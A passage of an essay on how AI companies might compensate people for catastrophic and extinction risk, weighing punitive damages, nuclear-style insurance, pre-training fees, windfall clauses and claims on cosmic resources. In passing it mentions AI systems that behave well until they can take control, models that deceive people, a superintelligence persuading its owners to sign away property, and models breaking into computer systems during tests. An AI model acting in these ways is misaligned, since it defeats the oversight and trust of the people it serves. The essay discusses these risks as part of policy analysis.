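The proposal avoids the rule that courts don't award damages for risk alone. The participants in the drug trial have real injuries, so they can sue, and their damages include a payment for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

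### Problems with punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove against most AI companies. Judges also worry that very large awards violate the constitutional right to due process, and the punitive damages in the drug trial are 200 times the ordinary ones. Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect courts to adopt his proposal on their own. State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice, and he thinks a statute might also ease the due process concern, since companies would know the rule in advance.

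Another difficulty is that juries would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects their figures to be erratic, and thinks companies might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that jurors don't have to be precise. If their errors aren't biased in one direction, a company deciding whether to release a model will expect to pay roughly the right amount. Jurors would also know how the system had failed, whereas a regulator has to judge the risk beforehand. Weil's point about the average is fair, but the errors will be biased if companies can afford much better experts than the people suing them.

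Companies might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil's formula partly guards against this. If a company halves the ordinary damages and leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, each remaining dollar of ordinary damages brings twice as much in punitive damages. But a company that eliminated all the small accidents would pay nothing, and Weil accepts that this could happen. Some dangerous systems might also give no warning, for example by behaving well until they were powerful enough to take control.

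Even if near misses are common, punitive damages for them can't cover the full cost of extinction. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, they can cover one only ten times as large. If the largest insurable loss is $20 billion, it would take 4.1 million near misses for every extinction to cover the $82 quadrillion that everyone's lives are worth by the figures above. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% would have to expect 410,000 lawsuits of $20 billion each.

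Punitive damages could still make companies safer without charging them the full price. A developer that expects to lose $20 billion if its model deceives people has good reason to find out whether it does. But the threat of such lawsuits doesn't give the girl in the village the compensation the company owes her.

### What nuclear insurance offers

The nuclear industry has an older way to collect more than one company can pay. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged private investment by capping what the operator of a nuclear plant could owe after an accident. Owners of American plants now pay for $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of every large reactor in the country have to contribute. The Congressional Research Service (2025)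 puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from 95 reactors.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) proposes a similar system for AI disasters and for accidents that could easily have become disasters. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not its customers or suppliers. This would reduce the number of lawsuits and let insurers commit more money to a single policy. Suppliers could still have a moral duty to compensate.

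Trout's main hope is that insurers would act as inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and sets premiums partly based on what it finds. The industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by telling the utility's board and the regulator about warnings the company had ignored.

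Weil rejects the cap because a company has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond it. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims. Also, engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe. Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps what a company can pay, and he doubts that raising the limit far beyond about $200 billion would make developers more careful. For a disaster that leaves survivors, he seems to be right that a high cap backed by insurance is better than unlimited liability for a company that can't pay, but the cap makes no difference for extinction.

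Friedman proposes a rule like the nuclear industry's: if an AI company couldn't pay in full for a catastrophe it caused, the other leading AI companies would have to cover the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. This goes further than joint and several liability, since even companies that had no part in the catastrophe would have to pay. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to watch one another and share safety methods. A company might take more risks if its rivals would pay for some of the damage, so Friedman suggests that it should normally have to use up its own money before they pay anything. He adds that companies can already take risks at the public's expense.

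### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. In his 2025 paper, Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks when insurers reduce accidents despite this. He had previously treated judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, as the main problem with AI companies, but to his surprise he concluded that it wasn't. A $20 billion bill could bankrupt many smaller developers, but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. He also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

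He thinks competition and overconfidence do more damage. Companies competing for customers neglect research on rare disasters because it wins them few sales. An insurer isn't in that competition, so it could require the research. But his conclusion depends on his $20 billion figure, which he chose because insurers could cover most of it. No AI company could pay $820 trillion, the price of a 1% risk of extinction, so all of them would be judgment-proof against a debt that size.

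Trout thinks the details of an insurance law would matter a lot. If it required many firms to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, and insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. He would instead require only the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, and forbid them to insure themselves through subsidiaries. Ideally the developers would own an insurer together, so that each would lose money if another was careless.

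Weil also made compulsory insurance central to a July 2026 proposal, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors. Weil argues that this gives the auditors a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the accident. But a large enough catastrophe would leave the insurer judgment-proof too, so it has no more reason than an auditor to worry about one. For losses that large, he recommends sharing liability among developers, government support like that already given to terrorism insurance, and the punitive damages he proposes.

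He adds that the precautions against small and large disasters are mostly the same. Better security, stronger containment during tests and closer monitoring of AI agents would help with both. That is plausible for many accidents, but less convincing for the danger that worries Hubinger most, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, because methods that contain today's models might not contain those successors.

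### Charging before the danger

The government could charge companies for risks that private insurers won't cover. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee each time they train a sufficiently large model. An agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be and regularly survey experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is. To encourage honesty, the agency would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. It could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

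The fee doesn't depend on an accident happening first, and a company would know the cost before deciding whether to train the model. But it is hard to match the fee to the danger. Trout criticises the US government's past fees for nuclear operators because they were based on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully. Weil objects to taxing AI for a similar reason. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but one AI model may be far more dangerous than another of the same size. Trout would base his fee on computing power, so he could repeat the mistake he criticises unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions.

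A government couldn't pay anyone after extinction either, as Trout acknowledges. For that risk, the fee is a tax, and it works only because the developer pays in advance. But an insurer that charges too little for ordinary accidents loses money when claims come in, whereas a government would never have to pay a claim for extinction, so it could undercharge without that loss. If it also wants its companies to win the race to develop AI, it will be tempted to keep the fee low, even if experts think it should be higher.

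No company could pay the $820 trillion fee for a 1% risk of extinction, so none could legally train a model that dangerous. The girl would receive nothing, but she wouldn't face the danger. If companies owed compensation only after an accident, a company that couldn't pay would already have done the damage.

Another way to act before an accident is the fine-insured bounty, which Extinction Bounties proposes using against dangerous AI research. Anyone who worked on a prohibited system would face a large fine, and whoever exposed the work first would collect the money. AI companies would have to insure against the fines, so their insurers would audit them closely. The proposal defines prohibited work rather vaguely, which would be unfair to researchers who could lose everything by guessing wrong. Researchers might also stop discussing safety problems with colleagues who could get rich by reporting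 them.

### Turning a deterrent into compensation

All these schemes are meant mainly to prevent disasters or pay the people injured in them. None, as proposed, would pay everyone exposed to the risk.

| Scheme | When the company pays | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's formula | After an accident | The victims, and a wider group that he leaves undefined |
| Weil's punitive damages | After a near miss | The people injured in it |
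| Nuclear-style insurance | Premiums in advance | The insurer, which pays accident victims |
| Shared liability | After a catastrophe that one company can't pay for | The victims |
| Trout's state fee | Before each large training run | Safety research and other public programmes |
| Bounties | After someone exposes prohibited work | The informer |

The participants in the drug trial would collect all $2 billion, even though they bore no more of the risk of the $1 trillion catastrophe than anyone else if it threatened everyone equally. Divided equally among everyone alive, the money would come to 24 cents each. Weil can accept giving it all to the participants because his aim is deterrence. If the purpose is compensation, the participants should keep the $100,000 for their injuries and perhaps a reward for bringing the case, and the rest should go to everybody. Hanson moved toward this view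 in June 2024, when he added that part of the money should go to "a much more diffuse recipient".

Trout's fee would be the easiest to turn into compensation, since the government could pay it out as an equal dividend. Suppose companies pay $82 billion in a year for a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Each of the world's 8.2 billion people would receive $10, which is the right compensation for someone who values her life at $10 million. A fee that matches the risk to people alive now would therefore raise the right amount to compensate them. If the fee also covered the loss of future generations, as Weil thinks liability should, the extra money would not be owed to people alive now.

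An ordinary insurer couldn't pay out its premiums like this, because it needs them for claims. A government would also have to keep whatever it collected for disasters that leave survivors. But nobody would be left to make a claim after extinction, so the government could distribute that part of the fee immediately. It would have to pay people abroad too, or the girl would get nothing.

Paying the dividend would leave less money for safety research, where Trout wants much of it to go. At $10 million a life, spending the $82 billion on research is worth more than the $10 dividend if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in a million. That seems likely, since some of the people building these systems put the risk above 10%. But research can only reduce future risk, and companies also owe people for the risk they have already imposed. Companies should pay for the research their models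 need as a cost of doing business, and pay the dividend as well.

A small dividend could do harm if people came to depend on it. Voters who received $10 a year from AI companies might oppose stopping a project even if fair compensation for its risk would be $1,000 each. The government should therefore publish the estimate of the risk along with the payment, so people can see whether the amount is fair.

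Charging in advance also weakens the argument that future people must pay because the companies can't. If a government demands the full fee before training begins, a company that can't afford it never creates the risk, and there is no debt to pass on. If the government lets the company go ahead without paying, the government should cover the shortfall before anyone asks people born later to do so. A company short of cash could instead offer shares or promise part of a future windfall, but it can promise only what belongs to it.

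## Whether cosmic resources are the right payment

A company that promises the girl in the village a galaxy is promising something it doesn't own. The galaxy may belong to nobody, to everyone now alive, or to everyone now alive together with everyone who will live later. Who would give something up to compensate her depends on which of these is true.

### What space law leaves open

More than 100 countries have joined the Outer Space Treaty. Article II bars countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The United States therefore can't lawfully annex Mars. It also can't give an American company title to it, because a government can't grant land over which it has no authority.

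Since Article II mentions only "national appropriation", some people have concluded that individuals may own land in space, and a few have sold plots on the Moon. Most space lawyers disagree. A title to land is worth little unless a state protects it, and a state that protected a private claim to part of the Moon would in effect be claiming that part itself. Article VI also makes states responsible for their citizens' activities in space.

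Lawyers disagree much more about material that someone has already dug up. In 2015 the United States passed a law allowing its citizens to own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg followed in 2017. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches even though nobody owns the sea. The comparison works for a few tonnes of ice from the Moon, but it works badly for a civilisation that takes a star apart to use its matter, because that uses up the star itself.

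These disputes are becoming practical near Earth. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, the cost of sending a kilogram into space has fallen from about $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and SpaceX is aiming for about $10. *One Small Step* (Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen, 2023) warns that the Artemis Accords, US-promoted principles for space exploration, do little to settle conflicts between companies that want to mine the Moon's ice and scientists. *Toward an equitable governance of space resources* (Dede) finds persistent gaps in international regulation as activity in space grows.

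The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further than the Outer Space Treaty by making the Moon the common heritage of humanity. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* explains that this principle aims to protect future generations and gives countries without space programmes a basis for claiming a share. But fewer than 20 countries have joined, not including the United States, China or Russia, and the agreement covers only the solar system.

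In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, Ternier compares two ways of sharing resources near Earth. One follows the rules for deep-sea mining, under which an international authority licenses miners and is supposed to share the benefits. In the other, which James Schwartz proposed, states hold mining rights, much as they now hold rights to radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union. Ternier tends to favour the deep-sea model. It could also suit future people better, because miners could pay when they mine and the people alive then could share the money, without anyone having to give away the whole asteroid belt at the start.

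The Outer Space Treaty doesn't give each living person a share of the stars. Article I calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind", but a right to use something isn't a share in owning it, just as being allowed to swim at a public beach doesn't entitle anyone to sell part of it. The treaty also doesn't define "mankind", so lawyers could argue either way about whether it includes people born in 2300. Any plan to divide the galaxies among people now alive would need a new treaty. Even that would settle only the legal question, because people born later could not take part in the negotiations.

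### Who pays under each kind of ownership

If people now alive own the cosmic resources equally, compensating them all equally from those resources leaves no one better off. Suppose the resources total *R* and there are *N* people, so each person owns *R*/*N*. If governments set aside an amount *S* as compensation and divide it equally, each person receives *S*/*N* and keeps (*R* − *S*)/*N*. These add up to *R*/*N*, the same share as before.

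If the girl received twice as much as an engineer at an AI company, the engineer would be helping to pay her. But their exposure to the risk doesn't justify paying them differently, because extinction would kill them both. The justification would have to be that the engineer helped to impose the risk.

If the resources instead belong equally to everyone who will ever live, including *M* future people, each person owns *R*/(*N* + *M*), and future people fund *M*/(*N* + *M*) of any share given to the living. *M* would be 10^16 if Earth supported a billion people at a time for another billion years and each lived for a century. With *N* at 8.2 billion, future people would then fund 99.99992% of the compensation. If space settlement brought *M* close to the 10^35 lives that Bostrom and colleagues mention, the living would fund practically none of it.

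The loss to each future person might still be small. If there are 10^20 reachable stars, each of these people owns about 10,000. Giving 1% of the stars to people now alive would take 100 from each future person and give each living person about 122 million. Such a small loss gives future people less reason to object, but it doesn't mean that they owe the compensation. Similarly, a bank clerk who takes a cent from each of ten million accounts has stolen $100,000, even if no customer notices.

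If nobody owns the stars, a settler who arrives to find them all taken has lost an opportunity. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a loss is a harm. John Locke thought that people could make unowned land their own by working on it, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick read this condition loosely, so that latecomers have no complaint if they are no worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. A settler who inherits superintelligent doctors and tireless machines could easily be no worse off. Michael Otsuka reads the condition much more strictly. He thinks each generation must leave the next one resources at least as valuable as those it acquired, which means the first people to claim the stars couldn't keep them forever.

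Even on Nozick's reading, living people do not yet own the galaxies, because a person has to do something to acquire a thing that nobody owns. Registering a galaxy in someone's name hardly counts as working on it. In 1494, about 15 months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, Spain and Portugal drew a line through the Atlantic and divided the lands beyond it between them, without knowing what they were dividing. The signatories of a treaty that divided up galaxies in the 2040s would have better maps, but they would have done no more to earn the galaxies than Spain and Portugal had done to earn those lands.

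Compensating people with unowned stars also lets those who imposed the risk avoid paying anything themselves. A driver who knocks down a garden wall doesn't compensate the householder by telling her about stones on a beach that anyone may take. If he collects the stones and brings them to her house, he contributes his time and petrol. An AI company could similarly compensate someone it has put at risk by building the probes and machines that make a distant star useful to her. The company's payment would be the cost of the machines and would not include the value of the star.

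### Making risk imposers pay from their own portions

Future people would have no reason to object if the risk imposers paid the exposed people from the imposers' own shares of cosmic resources. Suppose 820,000 people, or one in 10,000 of those now alive, count as imposers, including executives, senior researchers, large investors and government ministers. They forfeit everything they hold in space, and everyone else alive shares it equally.

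If the imposers start with a fraction *h* of what the living own, everyone else's portion grows by *h*/(1 − *h*). The table again assumes 10^20 stars.

| How the stars start out | Each other living person's portion | What forfeiture adds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal portions for people now alive | 12.2 billion stars | 1.2 million stars, or 0.01% |
| Equal portions for people now alive and 10^16 future people | 10,000 stars | 1 star, or 0.01% |
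| People now alive own everything, and imposers hold 30% | 8.5 billion stars | 3.7 billion stars, or 43% |

If everyone has an equal portion of the universe, forfeiture adds very little to anyone else's portion, because there are 9,999 other people for every imposer. It adds much more if the original division was so unequal that the imposers already hold a large part of the universe.

A gain of 0.01% could still be valuable. The Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses, so one extra star might be worth far more than the girl's claim, if she could use it. The percentages only compare what the imposers forfeit with what she would have anyway.

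Taking everything from all 820,000 people would also be too blunt. A junior minister who once voted for a subsidy owes much less than a founder who trained a model he believed might kill everyone. Each imposer should forfeit resources in proportion to their share of the debt and keep enough to live on, which would require only a small part of 12 billion stars.

If people can trade their portions of cosmic resources, a founder who forfeits his can later buy a thousand others with shares in his company. This purchase doesn't compensate the sellers for the risk, because they give up their portions in return, so he still owes them. A government that wants to make people pay for imposing the risk would have to collect from everything they own, including their assets on Earth. If it does that, it may not need to use cosmic resources as payment.

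### Promising part of a windfall

A company could also promise to pay from its future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous, and suggests a threshold of about 1% of world output, now more than $1 trillion a year. O'Keefe said in a Future of Life Institute interview (*Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, 2020) that the name comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and that Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford had liked the idea for some time but were unsure whether it was legal.

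O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law allows company directors to promise to give away a fortune, despite their duty to act in the company's interest. They reason that the company will probably never have to keep the promise and can benefit immediately from better relations with its staff, its customers and governments.

Suppose a company promises to donate 20% of its profits above the threshold, and one day its profits equal 5% of world output. It would then donate 0.8% of world output. At today's output of roughly $120 trillion, that is $117 a year for each person alive, and the girl would wait more than 860 years to receive $101,000. If output had grown 50-fold, she would wait about 17 years.

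This money would come from a risk imposer's own profits, which is a great advantage over giving people stars. But O'Keefe and colleagues want the clause to help people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality and ease the transition. It doesn't compensate people for risk, since a company with perfectly safe technology would donate as much as a reckless one with the same profits, and a reckless company that never signed would donate nothing. A separate body would receive the money, and it might reasonably decide that malaria nets do more good than equal payments to everyone.

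A company that has signed the clause could fairly subtract whatever reaches exposed people from the compensation it owes. To turn the clause into proper compensation, lawmakers would have to make it compulsory, set each company's percentage according to the risk it imposed, and send the money to the people it endangered.

### Claims that people can sell

In the epilogue to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, people may sell their claims on cosmic resources for things on Earth, though the supplement on space considers making them wait first. If the claims are equal, they can't also serve as compensation, because equal payments among everyone cancel out. Future people get whatever the plan reserves for later, plus anything they inherit or buy.

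The epilogue also describes a reserve of 10% for people who behaved altruistically. If a million people qualified, each would receive about 900 times as much from the reserve as the girl got from the remaining 90%. She could hardly qualify, since a child in a village has no opportunity to make AI safer. A tenth of what she might have received would instead reward other people, some of whom might be safety researchers at the companies that endangered her.

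Unlike compensation, the reserve gives a researcher who hopes for a reward a reason to speak up about a dangerous model now, while doing so can still help. But it rewards good conduct, and compensation has to go to whoever bore the risk. Giving the reserve to everyone who took no part in building AI wouldn't add much, because nearly everyone would qualify and they would mostly be getting back what they had put in.

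A critic of the plan makes the more basic objection that letting people sell their claims freely would create a permanent underclass. Rich people would buy most of the claims, and since nobody could earn a living by working any more, the sellers' descendants would never catch up. The critic thinks this matters even if the poor are very rich by today's standards, because how long people can live will eventually depend on how much energy they have, so someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

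In the 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. To prevent a similar outcome with space resources, the critic would ban their sale, as many countries ban the sale of organs.

A ban on selling, leasing or borrowing against her claim to a star would protect the girl from selling it for almost nothing in the first year, perhaps to the founder who endangered her. It would also make the claim worth much less to her, because her family may need a house and a doctor and couldn't use the claim to pay for them. A compromise would let her sell the income from her claim for 50 years at a time but never the claim itself. Or the companies could pay her in money, which is simpler and which she could use straight away.

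Tradable claims may also increase the danger before anyone receives them. The supplement raises the concern that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the crucial years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The critic replies that letting people buy galaxies with the wealth they held when superintelligence arrived gives them this reason to grab as much as they can. An investor who expects a galaxy for every few thousand shares won't wait patiently for safety tests. Equal claims that nobody could sell wouldn't have this effect.

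### What a star is worth

The best argument for paying in stars is that the debt may be too large to pay any other way. For a 10% risk, paying each survivor $1.11 million would take about $9.1 quadrillion, or 76 years of the world's current output. Stars also become available only if things go well, which is the only time anyone can collect. A company can therefore promise them without giving up money it needs for safety research today.

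Whether the stars are worth that much depends on their price, which nobody knows. Everything people own today is worth roughly $500 trillion. If all cosmic resources sold for that sum, each living person's equal share would be worth about $61,000, less than the girl's $101,000 claim for a 1% risk. But if there were 10^20 stars worth a dollar each, 101,000 stars would cover her claim, and paying everyone alive the same amount would take less than a thousandth of 1% of the total.

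The debt owed to living people for the risk of extinction doesn't support giving them first claim to most of the universe. If stars are practically worthless, they can't settle the debt. If stars are even slightly valuable, a tiny fraction of them is enough, and the size of the debt gives no reason to take the rest from later generations.

Payments other than cosmic resources could also be large enough. *Introducing Plan A* describes a "citizen's dividend" in the *AI 2040* scenario that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035. At that rate, a person would receive more than $1.11 million in one year, five years before superintelligence arrives and long before a probe reaches another star. The girl might not get the full dividend, because other countries join the American and Chinese agreement later in return for a share of the wealth. These figures assume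 extraordinary growth, as does any plan to settle other galaxies.

The Sun alone would probably be enough too. Split equally among 8.2 billion people, its output would give each person more than 2,000 times as much energy as all of humanity uses now. The Sun will shine for billions more years, so people alive now could take its output for a century and leave almost all of it to later generations. That would still raise the question of who owns the Sun, but future people would lose much less than if the living took permanent ownership of the galaxies.

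### Late payment and the wrong kind of payment

Unless the girl can sell her claim on a distant star or borrow against it, she might have to wait millions of years to use any of it. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light years away, and the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away.

Many exposed people won't live long enough to receive anything. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, as in *AI 2040*, around 870 million people will die first at the current death rate. The girl's grandmother may be one of them. She will have borne some of the risk, though less than the girl because she faced it for fewer years. Her family could inherit her claim, but that wouldn't help her, and the money might go to a great-grandchild born after the danger had passed. A yearly dividend from fees on AI companies would reach her while she was alive.

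Delaying AI makes this problem worse, even when delay is the right policy. Each extra year of safety research means another 62 million people die before they can receive any cosmic resources, including some who might have wanted AI companies to hurry.

The other difficulty is whether a star could replace what people lose. The philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. One gives people new means to the same ends, as when a driver who has injured a cyclist buys him a wheelchair so he can still get around. The other helps people pursue different ends, as when the driver buys the cyclist an expensive stereo because he can't go out any more. Goodin thinks the stereo is the poorer kind of compensation, even if it leaves the cyclist equally satisfied overall, because it gives him a different life from the one he wanted to live.

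Offering the girl a star seems rather like offering the stereo. AI companies risked her life, her family and her village, and owning part of another galaxy doesn't make any of these safer. Reducing other dangers to her would be a closer replacement for the safety she lost. If the companies add a percentage point to her chance of dying young, they could pay for vaccines, clean water and better roads that reduce it by a percentage point. That still wouldn't replace everything, because extinction would also wipe out her village, unlike a road accident. Spending on protection against pandemics would be a closer replacement, since they can also kill whole communities.

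The critic of *AI 2040* could answer that if energy buys years of life, then a star gives the girl more of exactly what the companies put at risk. This may be right for someone who wants to live for a million years. It means much less to a woman who wants to grow old among people she knows and leave them somewhere safe to live. (And on Goodin's view, the fact that a million years sounds like more doesn't settle the matter.)

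### Whether anyone would honour the claim

All these plans assume that property rights will survive superintelligence. Simon Lermen, an AI safety researcher, thinks they almost certainly won't. A property title is an entry in a government database, and it matters only because the government can enforce it. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, and the Spanish took it because they had the stronger army. Lermen doesn't see why a system far more powerful than any government would hand over the universe because some people held documents entitling them to it. Even a system that formally respected contracts might easily persuade its owners to sign everything away.

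Lermen adds that a system that truly cared about humanity would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander similarly considers superintelligences so benevolent that they level out human inequalities, either immediately or after a generation or two.

Alexander agrees with Lermen that property may not survive, but thinks it realistically could. Companies are trying to train their models to follow written guidelines, which include obeying the law. If that works, he expects the models to keep obeying the law as they become superintelligent, partly because nobody will have time to design a different system. Lermen doubts that guidelines written for chatbots will control a superintelligence. In 2026, models from several companies broke into real computer systems during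 tests, which suggests that the companies have not yet solved even the easier problem of controlling current models.

Someone who owes a debt shouldn't make the creditor bear this uncertainty. If her title has a 50% chance of surviving, given that humanity does, the promise has to be twice as large to be worth the same to her, so $101,000 becomes about $202,000. The companies offering her the title are also the ones whose mistakes could wipe it out.

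Her title could also fail if humans stay in control. Forethought suggests that the guardian on each probe could accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for instance after a vote by everyone. Once settlers outnumbered the people alive at the transition, they could vote to cancel or tax the old claims. To prevent this, the first generation would have to deny the settlers a vote on who owns the places where they live. Future people would then have to obey ownership rules they couldn't change, as well as give up the resources.

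These are good reasons to put off dividing the stars, or at least to make any division temporary. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests writing major treaties on space resources so that they lapse unless governments renew them. Delay would be unfair to the girl if the stars were all she could receive, but a company can pay her in money now, out of what it already owns. She can spend that money without waiting to learn which claims a superintelligence will respect.
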